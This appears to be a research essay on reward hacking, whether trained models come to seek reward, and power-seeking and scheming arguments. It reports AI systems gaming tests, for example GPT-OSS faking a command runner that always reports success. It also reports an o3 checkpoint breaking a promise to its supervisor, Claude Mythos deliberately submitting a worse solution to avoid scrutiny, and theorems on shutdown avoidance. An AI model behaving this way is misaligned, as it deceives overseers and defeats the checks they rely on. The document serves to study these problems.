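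In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reported a clearer case in which the wider effect did not appear. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, without giving them documents or hints about the flaws. The models found exploits fairly easily and came to use them often. Some exploits were elaborate. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. On the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

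Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce misalignment by reversing the inoculation prompt. Partway through training, they told the model that exploiting flaws was unsafe and completely unacceptable. Its reward fell briefly, then recovered as it returned to exploiting them, and its scores on the misalignment tests barely changed. Its reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. That weakens the experiment as a test of instructions, because by then the model had a well-practised habit it could carry out without considering the new instruction. A model given the prohibition from the first step might have learned something different.

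Both models became misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, the method that first revealed the effect, so they aren't simply immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about exploits might teach a model to see exploits as one trait and to associate that trait with a malicious character. But Anthropic and the UK team also found some emergent misalignment when prompts, rather than documents, described the exploits. Other possible causes include the variety of exploits, the training algorithm and the length of training, all of which differed between the three studies.

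The effect may also be rarer than published results suggest. One commenter on the post by Yudelson and Ivanov said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding exploits had failed and were never published. This is only one person's report, but it is a reason not to treat the Anthropic result as typical. Across the three studies, reward reliably produced specification gaming once models had tried it. Whether worse behaviour followed depended on some other factor, and nobody has yet varied the candidate factors one at a time, with enough repeated runs, to identify it.

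*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses one small Qwen model to compare penalties for detected gaming, which change the reward, with inoculation prompts, which do not. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the flaw. Testing each intervention on several starting models would show whether a prompt that works for one also works for another.

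Even then, the result would depend on how researchers test the trained model. If a model learns to exploit flaws under a prompt that permits it, then behaves well when tested without that permission, it may have kept a general motivation to follow instructions. Or it may have learned to misbehave only when the permission appears, much as the model in the language experiment refused questions only when it reasoned in a particular language. To distinguish these cases, researchers would also have to test it with the training prompt, on tasks where permission to exploit flaws would not excuse misbehaviour.

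Other changes to the wording of a test can also affect behaviour. Golechha and colleagues added different sentences to the prompts when they tested one of their misaligned Olmo models. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misaligned behaviour more than telling it to act ethically did, but the differences were small and they tried this on only two models.

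## Whether trained models come to seek reward itself

Rewarding exploits teaches models to look for flaws. Whether these models also seek reward itself depends partly on what "reward-seeking" means, and researchers use the term in at least three ways.

Turner uses the strictest definition, in which a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward over finishing the task, though it needn't think explicitly about reward. *Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about getting reward in many environments and acts on that reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a script that scores an evaluation,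 or a monitor that watches the model in use. The study, a collaboration between the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether models follow the grader when it rewards something different from what users or the developer want.

One agent can fit some of these meanings and not others. Suppose the coding agent believes its grader penalises for-loops, although the company prefers them. If it avoids for-loops, it is following the grader against the developer's intent, perhaps without any visible reasoning about the grader. It might still turn down a logged reward of 1 for writing no program, in which case it wouldn't be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Another agent might write a page of guesses about what the grader checks and then do what the user asked anyway.

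### What specification gaming can show

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether specification gaming in language models had refuted his original argument. He replied that the argument was about something else, because an agent that hard-codes test outputs doesn't have to care about the reward signal. He blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which covers both gaming a task and trying to raise the reward number for its own sake.

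Turner doesn't accept written reasoning as proof either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well", or it may be repeating what it learned from its training text about how AI systems think. It may also want reward as a means to some other goal. It is the kind of agent he argued against only if it values reward for its own sake, and the sentence alone can't show whether it does.

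He is right that the same behaviour can come from different motives, but his distinction is less clear in practice than in his definition. The definition requires that an agent earn reward without completing the task, and that it turn down an option to complete the task without the reward. A hard-coded program meets the first condition. Faulty tests provide the option in the second, because an agent that knows the right answer and knowingly writes the wrong one to pass a test has given up the task for the reward.

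Turner has written criteria for two versions of his prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. The first would be wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication described a trained system that meets three conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
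2. It learned this through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction, about the cause, would be wrong if the first were wrong and there were also evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI in the training text. Researchers could show this by replicating the result in a model that had never read about AI, or by reliably removing a model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI and finding that the behaviour persists. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also be evidence of this.

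The third condition makes the first prediction harder to refute than it would be under Turner's definition alone. An agent that always sacrificed the task to pass faulty tests would be a reward optimizer by his definition. But it would not tamper with the reward signal, so it would refute the prediction only if writing a deliberately wrong answer counts as deceiving the tests.

Turner supports his view with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, and even several times that number would be far below 1%. The experiment shows that tampering was rare in one model from 2024, but it is a poor guide to what happens if training goes on to reward tampering. At that rate, 100,000 trials would include about 24 cases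 of tampering for training to reinforce.

More recent models do try to find out how they are scored. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer, not to steal answer keys.

### Models that reason about their graders

The evidence for reward-seeking is strongest when the term means reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of responses and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict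 and answered 4. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition, because the model abandoned the user's task for the reward it expected. However, the researchers chose this example as an illustration, and the model didn't try to change the reward signal.

Models from Anthropic also reason about graders. According to the company's system cards, which describe its tests of each model, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader probably checked. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, monitoring the network's internal activity revealed signs of grader awareness even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, giving up some of its score because a perfect one might look suspicious to people checking its work.

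For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal signal associated with the grader. The model then earned less reward in training environments, so the signal influenced its behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the presentation habits that graders encourage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the Apollo and OpenAI study, treats Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

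### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed the grader would reward, and measured whether the models' behaviour changed.

The researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model to predict the text of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treat some claim as true. The model can then absorb the claim much as it absorbs facts in pretraining. The researchers did not describe the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a description as a test. The claims concerned three neutral matters of coding style: list comprehensions or for-loops (two ways of building a list in Python),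 single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. For each claim, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, so that the model could not just imitate an example.

Early trials with one party's preference at a time failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU regulation requiring list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

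The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants a feature $f$ and another party wants the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the share of responses that contain $f$, the grader gap is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{other party wants } f)$$

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader. The other party was the worldwide community of people who use coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. For most comparisons the researchers replaced each rate with its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a habit that already appears in 95% of responses can become only five percentage points more common.

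They applied this to four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the run. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies to cover three features, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three other parties, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each case. When neither party was the grader, the gaps changed much less. On a task that combines code with an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

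The effect also appeared in an evaluation of honesty. The model needs administrator rights to use an editing tool and finish its task, but the supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use the tool. Before the test, some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
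|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded task completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change came when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. In a second evaluation, where the model can falsify safety reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

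Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference on list comprehensions was 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS model and 86 for the version trained to exploit tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The gaps for the other two style features also rose. The exploits never appeared in the documents, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few exploits. But the comparison didn't include copies trained on the same tasks with sound tests, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding exploits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

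### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-OSS to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python problems, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the fine-tuning did move it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at showing whether a model has become more responsive to its grader than at showing which party the model follows most.

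Their main result is a change of this kind, but the late checkpoint also mentioned the invented preferences more often in its reasoning than the early one did. In the longest fifth of responses on ten of the tasks, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. To control for this, the researchers looked only at responses that recalled a preference correctly and misstated none. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. However, the test could use only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations and kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of those ten tasks. It is also unclear how much of the difference in recall they should remove, because a model that cares more about its grader might well think of the grader's preferences more often. Controlling for recall could therefore hide part of the effect they wanted to measure.

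Some other explanations fit the results less well. Every checkpoint could state the grader's invented preferences when asked directly, so late checkpoints hadn't simply learned them better. The gap also grew when the researchers compared responses of similar length and when they measured it in plain percentages. Both checkpoints rated the realism of the documents similarly for every party, although a model's rating of a document may not reflect how deeply the document changed its beliefs.

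The simpler method of stating the conflict in the prompt gave a different result. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership was 50 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 48 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69. In the other positions the researchers tried, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Højmark and colleagues conclude that this method can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints. One of their reasons is good: the late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, and some models openly treated the conflict as a trap. But they also fault the method for not showing the increase they expected, which is circular because the methods are supposed to determine whether reward-seeking increased.

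The study followed a single training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so its numbers don't describe the models people use. It gives good evidence that this run made o3 more responsive to beliefs about its grader, but much weaker evidence about how common or strong the effect is elsewhere.

### Wanting reward or reading it as a sign

A model might follow the grader because it wants reward, or because it treats reward as evidence of what people want. The study partly separates these two motives. In the documents, users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite of what the grader rewards, so a model that remembers both preferences can't be following the grader to please that party. In one transcript from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke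 the promise.

In most responses, though, the model may not have considered the conflict. When the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned an invented preference, it was almost always the grader's. In one example, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference could take it as a sign of good code, as a student might infer good style from a marking scheme. The contrast between preferences in the documents rules out this explanation only if the opposing preference also influences the response.

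Even a model that remembers both preferences might treat the grader as better evidence of what the company wants. An employee whose boss praises honesty but pays only for finished work may conclude that the company really wants finished work. Or the model might be following something the study didn't measure, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Researchers could test the first possibility with documents in which the company announces that its grader is faulty and that it doesn't want the behaviour the grader rewards. A model that treats reward as evidence of what the company wants should then stop following the grader, while one that seeks reward itself should continue.

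Højmark and colleagues also leave open why a model would seek reward. Their definition includes both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect some other goal. In the selection model, the first is a fitness-seeker and the second is a schemer, and the study can't distinguish them.

The results also don't refute Turner's first prediction. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning, as his second condition requires. But in the promise test the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it wasn't choosing reward over the task, and it never interfered with the reward signal. The study is strong evidence about whether models follow the grader against a developer's stated wishes, but only weak evidence about whether they optimise for reward in Turner's sense.

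### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why grader reasoning could grow during training. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on habits suited to the particular environment, such as always checking for a certain kind of error. Four quantities determine which kind takes over:

- *Propensity* is the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given environment.
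- *Skill* is how well the model performs with that reasoning and, as a separate number, how well it performs without it.
- *Learnability* is how quickly propensity and the two skills can change through training.
- *Transfer* is how much training in one environment changes the same quantity in another.

A model becomes more likely to reason about reward when attempts that do so earn more than the others. Its skills at reward-seeking and at following local habits each improve faster the more it uses them. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum, where reward-seeking no longer has an advantage. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore tends to win only if it starts ahead and local habits are slow to catch up, or if it improves fast enough to take the lead early.

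Training in more environments can help reasoning about reward become common if it transfers between them better than local habits do. Suppose such reasoning occurs in one attempt in a thousand and earns 0.2 more than local habits, until the habits earn just as much after 1,000 steps. With the standard softmax gradient and a learning rate of 0.1, training in one environment raises its frequency only from 0.100% to 0.104% in that time. If the model instead trains in many environments at once, and an update in each has a tenth of its effect in every other, reasoning about reward reaches half of all attempts within the same 1,000 steps with about 240 environments. If it starts ten times rarer, reaching half in that time takes about 2,500 environments.

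This simplified calculation ignores changes in skill until the habits catch up, but it shows the kind of relationship that *Physics of RL* describes. In the toy model, more varied training can offset a lower starting propensity, and the number of environments needed, plotted against the starting propensity, forms a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. The result also held in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in similarity to one another.

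The argument that trained models come to seek reward itself assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. Either assumption could be false, since sound tests would remove the advantage and one habit may work on every problem with the same kind of test. The o3 study can't show whether the variety of environments matters, because it didn't vary their number.

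*Physics of RL* also describes several of its model's simplifications as strong and unrealistic. The model sorts every attempt into one of two groups, adds up transfer between environments as if the effects never interfered, and assumes that getting better at the task by habit doesn't improve performance when the trained model reasons about reward. One commenter wanted it to include how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward helps only when the trained model already has the local skill, improving that skill directly might be more effective. Another noted that narrow motives could sometimes make the best strategy easier to find, which would favour habits. *Physics of RL* proposes testing its assumptions on small language models with known skills and propensities, but reports no such experiments.

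A further comment objects that the model merges two distinctions. One is whether an agent plans ahead, and the other is whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. These can combine in four ways, which the coding agent can illustrate:

| | Treats grading as fixed | Treats grading as changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Works out what the tests will miss and writes a program to exploit it | Plans how to get access to the reward log and alter it |
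| Doesn't plan ahead | Has a habit of hard-coding outputs because this earned reward before | Has a habit of overwriting the log because it once did so by chance and earned reward |

The objection is correct, and it affects what the model can predict. Earlier in the discussion, the author explained that the model doesn't specify how an agent thinks of reward. The agent might think of it as what the grader wants, what will change its parameters, or a number in memory. More varied training could therefore make reasoning about the grader more common without making tampering more likely. The author adds that a reward-seeker might even behave well where there is no grader, if it reasons about what a good grader would reward.

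## How reasoning from optimisation pressure can mislead safety arguments

Many arguments about the dangers of AI infer what a trained agent will do from what would score well. This inference can fail whether or not the agent seeks reward, and the mistake can leave people too worried or too relaxed.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

The best-known example concerns power. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as resources or staying switched on, because these help with so many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described an environment as a finite set of states and asked which actions are optimal under most of the possible reward functions over those states.

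They define an agent's power in a state roughly as the reward it could collect from then on by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, its power is the average of one such number, or 1/2. If the agent can choose to stay in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, or 2/3. With $k$ such states to choose from, its power is $k/(k+1)$.

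"Most" refers to a count of the ways to assign values to outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a nearby ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in the other four. If there were a thousand ways to survive and still only one way to die, dying would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

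Theorems by Turner and colleagues imply that if shutdown is a terminal state and the agent could settle in several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. But the theorems concern policies that are already optimal, in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and don't show that training finds such a policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A designer who wants a robot to stop on request can reward it for stopping. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking policy takes power away from anyone else. Turner has since said that he was wrong to focus on optimal policies, though he thinks the theorems may still be informative about agents that plan with a utility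 function of their own.

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. Roughly, a training process is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if, whenever it produces an agent that chooses A, swapping some of the rewards would make it produce one that chooses B. If there are always $n$ such swaps, and they all lead to different reward settings, then

$$\text{settings that lead to B} \;\ge\; n \times \text{settings that lead to A}$$

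Turner and Tadepalli's argument requires the policy that training finds to depend on the rewards, though it needn't be the best policy. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects items in many rooms. DQN, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores so poorly that its agents never leave the first room, so changing the items' values can't retarget it. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and conclude that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power.

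The theorem answers the objection that trained policies aren't optimal, but its forecast depends on what you attach rewards to. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If you attach rewards to the moves themselves, climbing down is best in only a fifth of the assignments, so most of them lead to death. If you attach rewards to what could be on the screen a thousand steps later, most assignments favour survival, because a living player can reach far more screens. The theorem holds in both cases but gives opposite forecasts. Which forecast applies to a trained agent depends on whether it learned habits about actions or aims about outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions seems less concerning.

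Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned a goal in training, not necessarily the reward. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose between shutting down and carrying on. The agent receives reward for shutting down only once, but can receive reward repeatedly from a state it can keep returning to. If there are $n$ such states and the agent cares enough about later rewards, carrying on is the better choice under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or 90% when there are nine such states.

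The true share can be much higher than the formula guarantees. Suppose there is only one such state, the agent can stay in it forever, and the discount factor is 0.9, so staying is worth ten times a single visit. If the rewards for shutdown and for that state are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, 95% of goals favour carrying on, although the formula guarantees only half.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely it is to hold. The assumption probably describes neural networks poorly. They illustrate the set with the two goals from CoinRun, but their definition also includes goals that give every unfamiliar state an arbitrary value, and a random draw would nearly always produce one of those.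 A real network carries over features it has already learned. If training rewarded it for stopping on request, it might well stop in new situations too, but under a random draw that training would have no effect on what it does there.

An argument about which goals training strengthens is a better way to connect optimal policies to trained ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with broad unintended goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high reward, which would reinforce those goals, and it would seek power more directly once it noticed that training was over. Researchers can look for evidence on each step, such as whether these goals influence behaviour during training. But an agent with the intended goals could earn the same reward, so the argument still needs a reason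 to expect the unintended ones.

Even an agent that values power might not go to extremes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that trained agents will place very little value on what happens to people, or enormous value on something else. Thorstad thinks that no known case of goal misgeneralisation has produced values nearly that extreme.

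His evidence that language models will generalise better is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it answered no, for sensible reasons. That shows the model can recognise a terrible plan, but not what a model will do after reinforcement learning has rewarded it for ignoring such objections. In the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint recalled such an objection and broke its promise anyway.

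*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but concludes that it has limited predictive value. In many situations, no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others, so the idea can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more useful where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but nobody can safely test its predictions in those situations.

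### Counting the goals that fit

The random-draw argument is a *counting argument*, like the one for scheming mentioned earlier. The reasoning is that many goals would lead an agent to score well in training, but developers intended only a few of them, so training will probably produce an unintended one.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined the argument for scheming in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The strict form of the argument treats the number of goals as a guide to their probability, so if there are far more schemers than other high-scoring agents, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so unless there is some reason training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves serious weight. He put the probability of scheming at about 25%,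 assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

The step from numbers to probability can fail because goals aren't equally likely. If there are $N$ unintended goals, and each is on average $w$ times as likely as the intended one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{unintended})}{P(\text{intended})} = N \times w$$

If there are $N$ unintended goals, each $w$ times as likely as the intended one, the chance of an unintended goal depends on both numbers. With a million unintended goals, the chance is about 9% if $w$ is one ten-millionth and about 91% if $w$ is one hundred-thousandth. Nobody has measured $w$, and $N$ isn't well defined because you can always describe goals more finely. "Gain power for a century" and "gain power for a century and a day" could count as one goal or two, and the choice doesn't affect what training does.

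In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into two classes from 100 labelled examples, and you test it on 20 more. There are about a million ways to label the new pictures, and only one is entirely correct. Someone who counted labellings would expect the network to do no better than chance, yet trained networks often do very well. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has anything like a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with any of a huge number of candidates.

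Defenders of counting arguments, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replied that the overfitting example counts rules when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts parameters, and a simple rule may correspond to many more settings than a complicated one, which would make the success of neural networks less surprising. This reply supports counting in principle, but it also makes the argument for scheming much harder to carry out. Someone would have to estimate how many parameter settings produce a schemer and how many produce an agent with the intended goal, and a long list of possible goals doesn't provide that estimate.

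The objection is also limited, because success on new pictures shows that networks generalise well to examples like those in training, while worries about scheming concern different situations. CoinRun agents could complete new levels skilfully and still run past the coin when researchers moved it. The objection also doesn't refute Carlsmith's looser version of the argument, since he never assumed that every goal was equally likely. His version is a reason to include scheming among the possibilities, but gives little guidance on how probable it is.

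A counting argument is more persuasive if it comes with an account of how training settles on a goal. If a network first learned general planning and only later acquired a goal, chance might determine which goal it acquired, and the number of possible goals would matter. If planning instead grew out of habits that already helped with the task, the goals closest to those habits would have a large advantage. Researchers can investigate this in small agents by repeating training with different random seeds and testing which goals appear. For long-term goals in language models, they would first need a reliable way to identify the goal.

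### Looking for a reward that is safe to maximise

Some safety researchers have looked for a reward function that would lead to good results even if an agent maximised it perfectly. Turner thinks this search is misdirected, because trained agents won't maximise the reward that people specify. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he had already called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for alignment, based partly on the power-seeking theorems.

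The coding agent shows why this standard is too demanding. One of its optimal policies is to break into the computer that runs the tests and mark every test as passed. Any reward that a computer calculates and stores has an optimum of this kind if the agent has enough skill and access. A developer who rejected every reward with a dangerous optimum would reject sound tests along with faulty ones, even though sound tests are better to train on.

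Studying a reward's optima can still expose flaws that an agent can learn to exploit. Thorstad describes a system that was meant to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the top of the red brick when the system released it, and it learned to stand the red brick on end instead. Anyone who had asked how to maximise that height would have seen that stacking wasn't necessary. They might have predicted a different trick, such as lifting the brick as high as possible before letting go, but they would have found the flaw before training began.

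In an online exchange about Turner's essay, another researcher argued that developers have few tools as effective as the reward for shaping what an agent learns, so gradual improvements to it are worth making even if the agent never maximises it. Turner replied that he doesn't know how a change in reward affects the thinking a network develops, so he can't tell whether the change is an improvement. His doubt is justified for the agent's motives, but the effect on its behaviour in training is often clear. For example, repairing faulty tests removes the advantage of guessing what they will accept.

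Developers can get most of the benefit of studying optima by searching near the policy they are about to train. They can draw several thousand programs from the starting policy, score them, and have people read those that earn full reward but fail a second, more careful set of tests. If one program in a thousand uses an exploit, a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including it. Developers should repeat the search during training, because the policy changes and can start to find new exploits. The search can miss exploits that pass both sets of tests, so it helps to have people read some of the other high-scoring programs too.

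When an exploit is far from anything the agent does, restricting access to it may work better than changing the reward. Turner similarly advises keeping the button away from his robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. This protects against accidental presses early in training, but it is less useful for an agent that already understands its button and wants to press it.

### When a rewarded behaviour doesn't appear

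Someone who distrusts forecasts from reward can make the opposite mistake. Suppose developers train the coding agent with write access to its test file, see no attempt to edit the file, and conclude that more training won't lead to one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives two reasons to doubt this. Many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of specification gaming that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them. An agent might also try an exploit early on, receive a few penalties and never try it again, although a subtler version would have earned more. Either agent could look the same in the developers' records as one that would always refuse to edit the file.

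Turner and Tadepalli made a similar point about resisting shutdown. In 2022 they argued that optimal policies already had a reason to stay switched on, but that training an agent wasn't yet dangerous because agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to do it. Their explanation applies to fewer cases now, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could carry out long, complicated operations. If capable agents have the chance to resist shutdown and don't, that is some evidence that training hasn't given them an aim that calls for resisting, and it is better evidence than the same behaviour from agents that couldn't have resisted.

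A simple calculation shows how little a clean record may prove. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance that $N$ independent attempts all lack it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 3,000 programs without an edit, the true rate could therefore still be about one in a thousand. A training run that samples a million programs would then contain about a thousand edits, and each successful one could make further edits more likely. The attempts usually aren't independent either. A hundred programs for the same easy problem are weak evidence of what the agent would do on a hard one. Even an exploit that the agent has tried can stay rare for thousands of steps before it becomes common, as in the earlier example with three actions.

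The rate also depends on the set-up. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models didn't learn the flaws in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment until the prompts described them. More capable models, new tools or harder problems could have a similar effect. So if developers don't find a behaviour, that is evidence about the conditions they tested, and it becomes weaker as conditions change.

Developers can investigate why a behaviour is absent by introducing it deliberately. In a secure sandbox, they could fine-tune a copy of the agent until it edits the test file in 1% of its programs, and then resume reinforcement learning. If editing spreads, the reward favours it, and the original agent may not have discovered it. If editing dies out across several runs, something in training works against it, perhaps a penalty or a competing habit. The result may not carry over perfectly to the original agent,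 because fine-tuning could tie the behaviour to different reasoning from what the agent would have developed by itself.

Not every behaviour that would be rewarded will eventually appear. An agent with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an exploit on each attempt will almost certainly never find it, unless training first rewards simpler behaviour that leads towards it.

### Checking a forecast for the coding agent

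Turner still suggests reasoning about selection, mainly to generate possible failures, and then checking whether training has a plausible mechanism for producing each one. For the coding agent, whose tests are wrong on 5% of problems, developers could do this in five steps.

1. **Rank the candidate policies by reward.** If the agent can edit its test file, a policy that does so every time earns 1. Guessing what the tests will accept earns 0.80, and trying to write correct programs earns 0.76. The ranking gives two failures to investigate.

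2. **Ask which policies the starting policy can sample.** The developers collect problems whose tests they know to be faulty and draw 3,000 programs. Suppose 24 programs give the wrong output that the test requires, and none edits the file. Since test-guessing succeeds 80% of the time, the agent is probably guessing the tests in about 1% of its attempts. If guessing the tests and writing correct programs were its only two strategies, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, guessing would reach half of all attempts after about 13,500 steps of the ordinary softmax gradient, or 1,150 steps of the natural policy gradient. Training can therefore strengthen test-guessing from the start. File editing could still have a rate of up to about one in a thousand, so the developers can't rule it out in a long run.

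3. **List the policies and motives that tie.** An agent might guess the tests because it wants reward, because it wants power later, or out of habit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds a less obvious possibility. When an agent loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer to a faulty test, training may leave its wish to please the developers intact and teach it the false belief that they want hard-coded answers. All four agents could earn 0.80.

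4. **Name the tie-breaker.** The developers can read the reasoning that led to those 24 programs. If most of it treats the tests as a description of what the user wants, the mistaken belief has a head start, and a prompt such as "make all the tests pass" would probably reinforce it. This is only weak evidence, because written reasoning may not reveal the motive. If the forecast depends on one motive being simpler than another, the developers should record that nobody has measured this.

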